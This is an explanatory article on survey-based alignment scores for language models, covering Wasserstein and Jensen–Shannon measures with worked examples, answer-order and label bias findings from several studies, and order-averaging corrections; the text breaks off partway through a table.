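# Answer-order bias and near-uniform answers in survey-based alignment scores for language models

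## How is a model's similarity to a surveyed population measured?

Researchers ask a language model questions from public opinion surveys and score how closely its answers match those of the people surveyed. Papers call this similarity score "alignment" or "representativeness". A score of 1 means that the model divides its answers among the options exactly as the population did. Researchers use these scores to argue, for instance, that a model reflects one country's opinions better than another's.

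Two artefacts distort the scores. Models often pick an option because of its position or letter, and an answer spread evenly over the options scores well whatever the question is about. Both result from how researchers ask the questions and compute the score.

### Why researchers use surveys

People ask chatbots about matters that have no correct answer, such as gun laws or the death penalty, so a model's answers can't be marked against an answer key. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines whose opinions those answers resemble. Surveys suit this purpose because experts choose the topics and test the wording, the multiple-choice format is easy to give to a model, and the results are broken down by age, party, religion and other traits.

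One reason to compare a model's answers with a population's is that a model which over-represents some opinions may promote dominant worldviews and make people's perspectives more alike, as Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Another reason is that a model could be useful in policy testing, market research and social science if it could stand in for survey respondents, as Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) note in *Emulate or Estimate?*. A similarity score helps check whether the model's answers resemble those of real respondents.

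Neither 2023 team presents a high score as a goal in itself. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and warn against optimising for it, because a model could raise its score by matching racist views and because no single answer can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Durmus and colleagues note that survey designers wrote the questions for people, so it is uncertain what the answers measure in a model.

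### From a question to a score

The standard procedure works on both kinds of model, base and instruction-tuned, because it uses only the model's prediction of the next piece of text. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to follow instructions or to please human raters.

The researcher first writes a prompt that contains the survey question, the options with a letter before each, and a cue for the answer. Durmus and colleagues' prompt also begins the model's reply, ending with "my answer would be (" so that a letter naturally comes next. Santurkar and colleagues keep the options in the survey's own order because for many questions that order is a scale, such as from "A great deal" to "Not at all". Order also affects which option a model picks. To get the view of a particular group, researchers add context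 to the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues try three versions: an answer to an earlier question about, say, party membership, a short self-description, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. Durmus and colleagues ask how someone from a named country would respond.

The model then assigns a probability to every token, or short piece of text, that could come next. The researcher records only the probabilities of the option letters, so the model doesn't have to write anything. A single pass through the model gives a probability for every option, whereas each human respondent picks just one.

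The letters' probabilities rarely add up to one, because the model also gives some probability to other continuations. Suppose the letters A to D get 0.06, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.02. They sum to 0.40, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.15, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05. These rescaled probabilities are the model's answer distribution. Rescaling hides how much of the model's probability originally went to the letters. Santurkar and colleagues found that the letters typically received at least 30 per cent on average, which they considered enough for the distributions to be more than noise. Some letters were missing altogether, because OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens and that of AI21 Labs only the 10 most likely. Santurkar and colleagues gave a missing letter either the lowest probability on the returned list or all the probability left over, whichever was smaller, which is an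 upper bound on its true value.

The human answer distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option. Santurkar and colleagues weight respondents using the survey's weights, which correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents. They leave refusals out of both the human and model distributions and compare refusals separately.

For each question, the researcher computes a distance between the model's and the population's answer distributions, divides it by the largest possible distance, and subtracts the result from one. The similarity score is the average of these values over all the questions.

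The standard way to get a model's answer distribution is to read its token probabilities, but some studies use other methods. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, sample answers instead, putting each question to a model ten times in each format with some randomness in the output. Grief-Albert and colleagues let models reply in free text and use a second model to sort the replies into the survey's categories. In a separate test, they ask for a verbalised distribution, a written estimate of the share of people who would choose each option.

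### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Much of the later work uses the two datasets that these 2023 papers introduced.

OpinionQA, from Santurkar and colleagues, covers the United States with 1,498 questions from 15 polls that the nonpartisan Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. The respondents came from Pew's American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 people whom Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Each poll covers a theme, such as guns, privacy or trust in science, and has about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents. Because Pew records respondents' traits, the dataset gives answer distributions for the whole population and for 60 groups defined by traits such as region, age, education, income, religion and party. The similarity score is 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answer distribution and that of the surveyed population, and N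 is the number of answer options, excluding refusal.

GlobalOpinionQA, from Durmus and colleagues, compares a model's answers with those of people in different countries. Of its 2,556 questions, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which interviews at least 1,200 adults in each country it covers. The dataset treats each country as one population, and Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that this hides disagreement within the country. The similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's and the country's answer distributions.

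*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) counts 138 countries in the dataset, but most of the survey questions were asked in only a few of them. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) kept only the questions that had been answered in all seven of its chosen countries, which left 245. Without such a restriction, the scores for two countries are averages over different questions, and that difference may account for part of the gap between the scores.

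### An example question and four distances

Suppose a question has four ordered options, chosen by 15, 45, 30 and 10 per cent of people, and a model puts all its probability on the second. The model's answer matches the most popular one but leaves out the 55 per cent of people who chose something else.

Here, pᵢ is the share of surveyed people who chose option i, and qᵢ is the model's share for that option. P and Q are the full distributions for the people and the model, and Σ denotes a sum over the options.

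*Entropy* describes one distribution by itself. It is low when the answers pile up on one option and high when they are spread out:

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The people's answers have an entropy of 1.78 bits. Dividing this by the maximum for N options, log₂ N (2 bits here), gives a normalised entropy of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's normalised entropy is 0, so the two distributions differ greatly in spread even though the same option is the most common in both.

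*Total variation distance* is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

TV = ½ (0.15 + 0.55 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.55

That is the 55 per cent of people whom the model leaves out, and it would be the same however far their answers were from the second option.

*Wasserstein distance* also counts how far the answers have to move. To turn the people's distribution into the model's, 15 per cent must move one step up from the first option, 30 per cent one step down from the third, and 10 per cent two steps down from the fourth. The total is 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.65. The same number comes out of the cumulative shares, meaning the share of answers on an option or any option before it. *ChronoCulture* (2026) computes it that way. With F(j) for the cumulative share up to option j, and a sum that runs from j = 1 to N − 1:

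W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(j) − F_Q(j)|

The people's cumulative shares are 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90, and the model's are 0, 1 and 1, so

W = 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.65

The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is three steps. The similarity is therefore 1 − 0.65/3 = 0.783.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how badly one distribution stands in for another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose a model gives all its probability to an option that 45% of people chose, while the rest of the people chose among three other options. The divergence from the model's distribution to the people's is log₂(1/0.45) = 1.15 bits. In the other direction it is infinite, because the model gave no probability to three options that people chose. A single infinite value would make the average over questions infinite.

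*Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint M, which is zero only where both of them are:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

In the example M is 0.075, 0.725, 0.15 and 0.05. On the first, third and fourth options the people's share is exactly twice the midpoint, and log₂ 2 = 1, so those terms are just the shares themselves:

KL(P‖M) = 0.15 + 0.45 log₂(0.45/0.725) + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.240

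KL(Q‖M) = log₂(1/0.725) = 0.464

JSD = ½ (0.240 + 0.464) = 0.352

The divergence lies between 0 and 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms (*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, 2026). Its square root is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, here 0.593, and the similarity is one minus the distance, or 0.407.

| Measure | Value for the confident answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.55 | 0.450 |
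| Wasserstein distance | 0.65 (of at most 3) | 0.783 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.593 | 0.407 |

The same answer to the same question scores 0.783 under OpinionQA's metric and 0.407 under GlobalOpinionQA's. A model that scores 0.8 on OpinionQA and one that scores 0.6 on GlobalOpinionQA may therefore match their surveyed populations equally well.

The lowest possible score also differs between the two measures. The worst possible answer to the example question puts all the probability on the fourth option, the least popular one. This answer scores 0.45 by Wasserstein distance and 0.129 by Jensen–Shannon distance. A Wasserstein score of zero is possible only if every person chooses one end of the scale and the model always chooses the other. Real populations seldom agree so completely, so the usable range of the score is much narrower than 0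 to 1.

### Ordered and unordered options

Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because many survey questions have options that form a scale. Suppose everyone answers "A great deal", one model puts everything on "A fair amount", and another puts everything on "Not at all". The first model is closer to the people, but total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon distance both equal 1 for each model, because neither model puts any weight on the answer people gave. The Wasserstein similarity on a four-point scale is 0.667 for the first model and 0 for the second. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for using the Wasserstein distance on a ten-point scale.

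The argument holds only when the answers form a scale. One GlobalOpinionQA question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue, with "Depends on the situation" as the last option. These four answers don't form a scale. Numbering them one to four would make "acceptable" closer to "unacceptable" than to "depends" under the Wasserstein distance, only because the survey listed them in that order. Zhao and colleagues, who use both datasets, keep the Jensen–Shannon distance for GlobalOpinionQA because, they say, its options are generally not ordinal and the dataset supplies no ordinal scores.

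Both datasets include questions that don't suit their metrics. The two sample questions that Durmus and colleagues use to introduce GlobalOpinionQA offer a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, plus a "Don't know", but the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of these answers. OpinionQA's metric uses the order, but Merzlyakova and colleagues count only about 40 per cent of the dataset's answer sets as properly ordered and describe the rest as weakly ordered or purely categorical. Santurkar and colleagues adjust one common case by hand. They number the options "Very good", "Very bad" and "Neither good nor bad" as 1, 2 and 1.5, so that the neutral answer falls in the middle.

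A researcher could instead choose a distance measure to suit each item. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) compares models with survey data on voters' traits this way, using the Wasserstein distance for ordered traits such as age and income and the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered ones such as gender. But the two sets of results then no longer share a scale, as the example question shows.

### The divergence or its square root

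Papers that name the same measure may calculate it differently. Durmus and colleagues score models with one minus the Jensen–Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, follow them on GlobalOpinionQA and include the square root in their formula. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* also cites Durmus and colleagues for its measure, but describes it as one minus the *divergence*. If it did leave out the root, the confident answer to the example question would score 0.648 on its measure and 0.407 on Durmus and colleagues'. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which compares models with a survey of security experts, also gives the divergence without the root.

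The similarity also depends on the base of the logarithm. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 lowers the Jensen–Shannon distance in the example from 0.593 to 0.494 and raises the similarity from 0.407 to 0.506. Shi and colleagues' formula does not specify the base. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) specifies both the square root and the base, but says its GlobalOpinionQA values are still not comparable with other evaluations, because it selects questions and constructs the models' answers differently.

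Taking the square root of the divergence preserves the ranking of models on a single question, but can change it when scores are averaged over several questions. Suppose one model has divergences of 0 and 0.5 on two questions, and another has 0.2 on both. The second model is closer to the population by average divergence (0.20 against 0.25), but the first is closer by average distance (0.354 against 0.447). The square root increases small divergences by a larger factor than large ones, so average distance favours a model that is exactly right on some questions and far off on others.

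## How far do an answer's position and label decide what a model picks?

In many models, much of the answer distribution depends on how the options appear in the prompt, yet a similarity score counts all of it as the model's response to the question. A model may favor an option because of its place in the list (position bias) or because of its letter or number (label bias). If a researcher always keeps the survey's own order, with A first, either bias can be mistaken for an opinion.

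### A census questionnaire for 43 models

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) measured these biases by giving 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey. The models have between 110 million and 175 billion parameters and include base models such as GPT-2, Pythia and GPT-3, and instruction-tuned models such as Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4. A later version of the paper added the Llama 3 models of 2024.

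The census questions ask for facts about a person, such as sex, schooling, health insurance, employment and income. A model has no such facts to report, but the questions are useful here because the Census Bureau publishes the answers of about 3.2 million people, and the spread of answers differs widely from question to question. People are split almost evenly between men and women, but most answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. A model whose answers followed the population would split them almost evenly on the first question and mostly answer "No" to the second.

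Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the standard procedure of lettered options and token probabilities. They asked each question with the options in the survey's order, then repeated it with the options rearranged. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so "male" was sometimes A and sometimes B. The number of possible orders rises from two for a question with two options to 720 for one with six, so the researchers tried at most 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options. They tried at most 50 for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI charges for each query.

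### In a fixed order, spread follows size

With the options in the survey's order, the spread of a model's answers varied little between questions and much more between models. Each model had a similar normalised entropy on the questions about sex, health insurance and giving birth, although people's answers to the three differ greatly in spread. Entropy rose with model size, and each tenfold increase in the number of parameters added about the same amount, whatever the question.

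Someone who saw only these results might conclude that larger models represent more varied populations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected instead that the models were reacting to the letters, and they tested this with a measure they call *A-bias*:

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

A-bias is P(A) − 1/k, where k is the number of options and P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the letter A, averaged over the different orders. Each answer appears under A equally often, so a preference for one of the answers cancels out. For example, if a model gives "female" 70 per cent under either letter on a two-option question, A gets 70 per cent in one order and 30 per cent in the other. The average is 50 per cent, so A-bias is 0. A model that gives A 80 per cent in both orders has an A-bias of 0.3. With two options, A-bias ranges from −0.5 if the model never picks A to 0.5 if it always does. With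 four options, it ranges from −0.25 to 0.75.

All the models had substantial A-bias, and the instruction-tuned models had about as much as the base models. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter whatever the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest this may be because only models above a certain size can answer lettered multiple-choice questions.

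A-bias also explains the link between size and entropy. A model that puts 95 per cent on A in every two-option question has a normalised entropy of 0.29 on each. A larger model with a weaker A-bias, putting 60 per cent on A, has an entropy of 0.97. Neither value depends on how the population answered. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over the different answer orders, the link between size and entropy disappeared.

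### What reversing the options does to a result

The census question about sex lists "male" first, and in that order GPT-2 seems to represent a population with too many men. If a researcher lists "female" first, the same model seems to represent one with too many women.

On a question with an ordered scale, the effect of answer-order bias on a similarity score depends on where most people's answers fall. Suppose 70, 20, 8 and 2 per cent of people choose the four options, and a model always answers A, whatever the options say. OpinionQA's metric, which uses the Wasserstein distance, gives this model 0.86 if the most popular answer comes first and 0.14 if the researcher reverses the list. A survey that tends to put popular answers first would make such a model look well aligned.

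Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got very consistent census results when they tried eight other versions of the prompt, including the chat-style prompt of Durmus and colleagues and one that asks "What is your sex?" instead of asking about "this person". They also repeated the main experiments with the Pew and World Values Survey questions behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and the results were very similar. This second check matters more here because a model might respond differently to a question about its opinion than to one about its sex. They left OpenAI's models out of both checks because of the cost.

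### Is it the letter or the place?

A always came first in the tests above, so A-bias could come from the letter, its position or both. In further experiments with GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues varied letter and position independently. The question about sex, for example, has four forms, because either answer and either letter can come first. For each model and question, they collected answer distributions for 3,000 random arrangements. They then tested whether the probability was even across letters and, separately, across positions.

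Most models had both biases on most questions. Label bias affected more questions than position bias, and the preference for A was generally stronger than the preference for the first position, especially in smaller models. Both biases were less common in larger models, but position bias declined more, and label bias remained very common at every size. With 3,000 arrangements, the test can detect small departures from an even split, so these counts measure how widespread the biases are, not how large they are.

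The researchers guessed that small models favoured the label A because "A" is often the first word of a sentence in English. To test this, they replaced the label B with I, since "I" begins sentences even more often. Small models then favoured I instead of A, as expected.

They also tried labels that are about equally frequent in written English, beginning with R, S and N. Label bias became somewhat less common, but position bias became much more common, in models of every size. Without an attractive letter to pick, the models therefore relied more on the order of the options rather than on their content.

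Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, also tested the effect of an answer's letter separately from that of its position, but used exam questions, which have correct answers. They tested 20 models on MMLU (which covers 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Order had a large effect even on these questions. The 30-billion-parameter Llama model got 53.1 per cent of the MMLU questions right in their original order, 68.2 per cent when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2 per cent when it was always D.

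Zheng and colleagues grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer (A, B, C or D) and calculated the percentage the model got right in each group. They used the standard deviation of these four percentages as their measure of bias, because a model without a favourite letter should do about equally well on each group.

They then changed the prompts in two ways. Shuffling the letters, so that the options might run B, D, A, C, breaks the tie between letter and place. If place were the cause, the imbalance between letters should mostly vanish. Removing the letters altogether leaves only the place to influence the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these results:

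| Options as GPT-3.5 Turbo saw them | Imbalance on MMLU | Imbalance on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the usual order | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Shuffling changed little, but removing the letters cut the imbalance by about four fifths, so the letters were the main cause for this model. Averaged over the 20 models, removing the letters lowered the measure by 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC-Challenge and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA.

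Removing letters also changes how a model has to answer, and some of the drop may come from that change. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the whole option. For the open models, the researchers compared the length-adjusted probabilities of the full option texts. Accuracy also fell by an average of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA.

The position bias that remained without answer letters followed no clear pattern. It was marginal in GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 13-billion-parameter Llama, but still pronounced in the 30-billion-parameter Llama. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, removing the letters raised the imbalance on ARC-Challenge from 6.0 to 11.5 but lowered it on CommonsenseQA. Zheng and colleagues suggest that position bias and letter bias can work against each other, in which case removing one exposes the other.

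### Which letter do models prefer?

Both teams conclude that an answer's label usually affects the model's choice more than its position does. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a consistent bias towards A, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that the favoured letter varied between models. On 1,000 MMLU questions with the correct answers divided equally among the letters, the 30-billion-parameter Llama chose A 34.6 per cent of the time and D 15.8 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3 per cent, and A less than 25 per cent of the time.

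The favoured option differed even between models of the same family with the same training data, and it could also change with the prompt. The 30-billion-parameter Llama tended to avoid C when the prompt contained only the question, but favoured C when the prompt also included five worked examples.

A single cause, such as the frequency of "A" in English, is unlikely to explain all these findings. Model size may explain part of the conflict. The swap from A to I occurred in small models, and the smallest open models that Zheng and colleagues tested have 7 billion parameters. Models that can hardly answer multiple-choice questions may choose labels that are frequent words, while larger models may have less predictable preferences.

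The type of question may also matter. On an exam question, a model's knowledge of the correct answer can counteract its preference for a letter. A survey question has no correct answer, so a weak preference could affect the result more. The percentages from exams therefore can't be used as estimates for surveys, even if the mechanism is the same.

A preference for one answer slot causes more trouble when comparing models if it varies from model to model than if they all share it. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values with two options per question, that if the answer that counts towards a score is always in the same slot, each model's preference for that slot adds a constant amount to its score. Two models with the same values but different slot preferences would then get different scores, and adding more questions in the same format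 wouldn't remove the difference.

### How order affects people

Survey respondents also react to order, so a model that stands in for them should perhaps do the same. Didenko and colleagues summarise the usual account in survey research. People who read the options tend to favour early ones (a *primacy effect*), as they may settle on the first acceptable option. People who hear the options tend to favour late ones (a *recency effect*), as they remember those best. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) describe the effects in people as generally modest in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*.

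Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models still favored the option labeled A when it was not listed first. This A-bias therefore differs from the human primacy effect, which depends on an option's position, and people have no comparable preference for a letter.

In 2024, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, made a broader comparison. They took opinion questions from the Pew surveys that OpinionQA uses and rewrote them in ways that are known to sway people. Five kinds of change target five human biases:

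- a leading question that invites agreement
- "forbid" in place of "not allow"
- options in reverse order
- an added "don't know"
- a scale with or without a middle option

Three control changes add typing errors or jumble letters within words, which doesn't change people's answers. A human-like model would ignore these three and react to the other five changes. The full set has 2,578 pairs of questions, and 271 of them test the order of the options.

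The nine models were six versions of Llama 2, a tuned Llama 2 called Solar, and two versions of GPT-3.5. Tjuatja and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each form of each question and averaged the change between forms. The table shows the change from reversing the options and the change from jumbling the inner letters of longer words, both in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant.

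| Model | Options reversed | Letters jumbled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.9 | −0.3* |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1 | 3.2* |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −9.8 | 12.7 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | −9.3 | 10.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | −0.5* | 15.0 |
| Solar | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7* | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −11.1 | 11.9 |

Tjuatja and colleagues count a positive change as primacy, the human tendency to favor answers listed first. Their printed formula makes this doubtful. It subtracts the number of "a" answers to the original question from the number of "d" answers to the reversed one. On a four-option question, these are the same answer, listed first in the original and last in the reversed version. Taken literally, the formula would therefore give a positive value when the model chose that answer more often in last place, which would be recency.

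On either reading, the models don't share one tendency. The three Llama 2 base models have positive values, while their chat versions have negative or near-zero values. The 13-billion-parameter base model reacted to answer order almost twice as strongly as the 7-billion-parameter one, so larger models aren't always less sensitive to it.

The results in the control column weaken the idea of a human-like respondent just as much. Reversing the options had no significant effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but jumbling letters moved its answers by 16 points. None of the nine models matched people on all five biases, and all nine reacted significantly to some of the controls. The researchers compared only the direction of the effects because most earlier studies of people didn't report effect sizes. Their results therefore can't show whether reversing the options sways a model more than it sways a person.

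People with firm opinions are less likely to change their answers when the form of a question changes. For models, Tjuatja and colleagues measured uncertainty by normalised entropy and correlated it with the size of the order effect. The correlation was −0.66 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and 0.47 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model.

The negative value means that the answers that looked most confident shifted most, the reverse of the human pattern. Label or position bias would produce this result. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one position or label, its answer looks certain, but reversing the list moves that probability to a different option.

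A similarity score does not show whether answer order affects a model's choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct matched Pew's respondents almost equally well, but reversing the options changed GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's answers by 11.1 points and had no significant effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Williams and colleagues checked for order effects in 2026, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and Phi-3-mini, an instruction-tuned model from 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters. They reversed the response scale in a random half of the samples, converted all answers back to the original direction, placed them on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the averages.

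The two averages differed by about 0.20, whereas they would be the same without any order effect. When the researchers told the model to answer as an American, for example, the average was 0.47 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed one. The gap ranged from 0.17 to 0.23 across the ten demographic groups they asked the model to imitate. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.30 in OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3-mini with extra training on Reddit posts from the same groups. Because the gap appeared in both the prompted model and OpinionGPT, Williams and colleagues attribute it to the underlying model.

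A shift of 0.20 is four fifths of a step on a five-point scale and 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the gap between their averages, so on ordered questions the scaled distance between Phi-3-mini's answers in the two orders is at least 0.20 on average. If a researcher treated the reversed answers as a population and scored the original ones against them, the model would get at most about 0.80 on OpinionQA's metric.

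The original order gave higher values in every group, so Phi-3-mini leaned towards later options. This is closer to the recency effect in listeners than to the primacy effect in readers, although the model receives text. The prompt may have contributed, because its one sample answer is number 4, the last in its four-option list. Williams and colleagues suggest that the model's small size may explain why the effect is so strong.

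Other models besides Phi-3-mini also prefer late options. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models World Values Survey questions in more than 167,000 simulated interviews, using ten kinds of change to the wording or the options. All nine favoured the last option in the list, some much more than others. Larger models were generally more robust, but all remained sensitive to paraphrased questions and to several changes at once.

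This is compatible with the census study, in which models favoured A and A normally came first, if label and position can bias a model in different directions, as Zheng and colleagues suggest. A model may be biased towards both the letter A and the end of a list, with the prompt's format determining which bias is stronger. A researcher who finds a bias towards the first option in one format therefore can't assume the same direction in another.

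The shift in the most capable models of 2026 is probably smaller than the 0.20 in Phi-3-mini, because Rupprecht and colleagues' larger models were steadier and position bias declined with size in the census study. These measurements don't show how much smaller. Large models can still be biased, however. Label bias stayed common in the largest models for which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated it from position. Didenko and colleagues also cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4, a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2023, chose the same slot up to 91.67 per cent of the time.

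Commercial models are also harder to test. Their providers rarely reveal token probabilities, as Didenko and colleagues note, so a researcher has to ask each question many times in each order and count the written answers. Some replies may not be valid answers. When Tjuatja and colleagues tried to include GPT-4, it gave on average only about 21 valid answers in 50 attempts, and none to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its replies tended to begin with phrases such as "As a language model", and the researchers left it out of their comparison.

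## How can order effects be removed, and what is left?

The usual remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the answers. Survey researchers similarly give different respondents different orders so that order effects cancel across the sample. A single model can answer in every order, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the average of its answers the *adjusted response*. Averaging removes a fixed bias towards a letter or position, but it can also hide a real preference, which makes the nearly even answers it produced in the census study harder to interpret.

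### Averaging over orders

To compute the adjusted response, a researcher follows each option through the different prompts. If "male" is A in one prompt and B in the next, the researcher takes the probability of A from the first and the probability of B from the second, and averages them. With m orders, numbered t = 1 to m, the adjusted share of option i is

adjusted(i) = (1/m) Σ P(letter of option i in order t)

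Using every order soon becomes impractical, since even four options need 24 prompts. Zheng and colleagues therefore use *cyclic shifts*, which repeatedly move the first option to the end of the list. Four options then need only four prompts, and each option appears once under each letter. Other sets of four orders with this property gave similar results. Cyclic shifts keep most neighbouring options together, so if an option is chosen more often when it is next to a particular alternative, some of that effect remains.

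Balancing the orders matters more than using many of them. Suppose a model always picks the first of ten options. Ten cyclic shifts put each option first once, so every option gets exactly 10 per cent. With 50 random orders, chance puts some options first more often than others, so an option's share would typically be about 4 percentage points too high or too low. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used at most 50 orders for OpenAI's models, so a little order bias may remain in those models' answers to questions with many options.

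Shuffling an ordered scale produces odd lists, such as "Agree, Strongly disagree, Neutral". A researcher can instead reverse the scale for half the samples. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares people and models in a survey experiment, uses both directions by keeping the numbers in place and reversing their labels. *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI-mediated communication distorts people's messages, treats trying all orders as impractical and uses a reversed scale as a check, which moved one of its summary measures only from 0.570 to 0.584.

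Reversing the answer order corrects the average answer better than it corrects the distribution. If a model always picks the first option on a five-point scale, half of its pooled answers from the two orders will be "Strongly agree" and half "Strongly disagree". The average is the middle of the scale, as it should be for a model that ignores the content, but the distribution resembles that of a polarised population. Reversal does not remove any bias towards the middle option, because that option stays in the same position.

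Instructions remove less of the order bias than reordering the options does. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, the imbalance between letters on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced it to 4.5, while cyclic averaging reduced it to 1.1.

When a researcher can run only a few queries, varying the answer order helps more than repeating the same order. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment that compared the two at equal cost when models judged pairs of answers. GPT-4's agreement with human judgements was 60.9 per cent with repeats alone and 62.5 per cent when the researchers also swapped the order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6 and 58.7 per cent.

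### A model that chooses by position alone

Suppose a model ignores what the options say and always gives the same share to each place in the list. Call the share of place r w(r). The shares add up to one:

w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n) = 1

Among all n! orders, a given option stands in place r in exactly (n − 1)! of them, since the other n − 1 options can fill the remaining places in any order. Its adjusted share is therefore

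adjusted(i) = (1/n!) Σ (n − 1)! w(r) = (1/n) Σ w(r) = 1/n

Every option gets the same share, whatever the values of w(r). The proof for cyclic shifts is even shorter, because each option appears in each position once. This proof also covers label bias as long as the letters stay in alphabetical order, since each letter then always marks the same position.

A model that puts 97 per cent on A in every prompt has an adjusted response with a normalised entropy of exactly 1. So does a model that gives each of four opinions 25 per cent in every order. A researcher can tell them apart by looking at the answers before averaging, which are lopsided for the first model and even for the second.

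A model that responds to neither the position nor the content of the options gives each of four options 25 per cent in every order. Its answers match those of a model that represents an evenly divided public, although it would answer any other four-option question the same way. An even response after adjusting for order is therefore not enough to show balanced opinion.

With two options, the converse also holds. If the adjusted response is exactly 50:50, the model gave A the same share in both orders, so swapping the answers made no difference. With more options, content effects that differ between orders could cancel by coincidence and also produce a uniform adjusted response.

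### How averaging shrinks a real preference

Most models respond partly to content and partly to position. For example, a model might favour "yes" over "no" by 70:30 based on content, and favour the first slot by 80:20 when it has no preference between the answers. Suppose that the odds from these two influences multiply, where the odds are the probability of one answer divided by that of the other.

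The preference has odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 and the pull has odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4. With "yes" first, the odds of "yes" are 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, a probability of 0.903. With "yes" second, they are 2.33/4 = 0.583, a probability of 0.368. The plain average is

(0.903 + 0.368)/2 = 0.636

The average is about a third closer to an even split than the preference is. Because probabilities can't go above 1, the pull adds only 0.203 to "yes" when it favors that answer, but subtracts 0.332 when it doesn't.

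Averaging the logarithms of the odds avoids this, because the pull adds log 4 in one order and subtracts it in the other:

½ (log 9.33 + log 0.583) = log 2.33

Odds of 2.33 correspond to a probability of 0.70, the original preference. With more than two options, the same method averages each option's log-probability over the cyclic shifts and rescales the results to sum to one.

The stronger the pull, the more the plain average shrinks the preference, as the table shows for the same 70:30 preference:

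| Pull to the first slot | "Yes" when first | "Yes" when second | Plain average | Normalised entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.88 |
| 60:40 | 0.778 | 0.609 | 0.693 | 0.89 |
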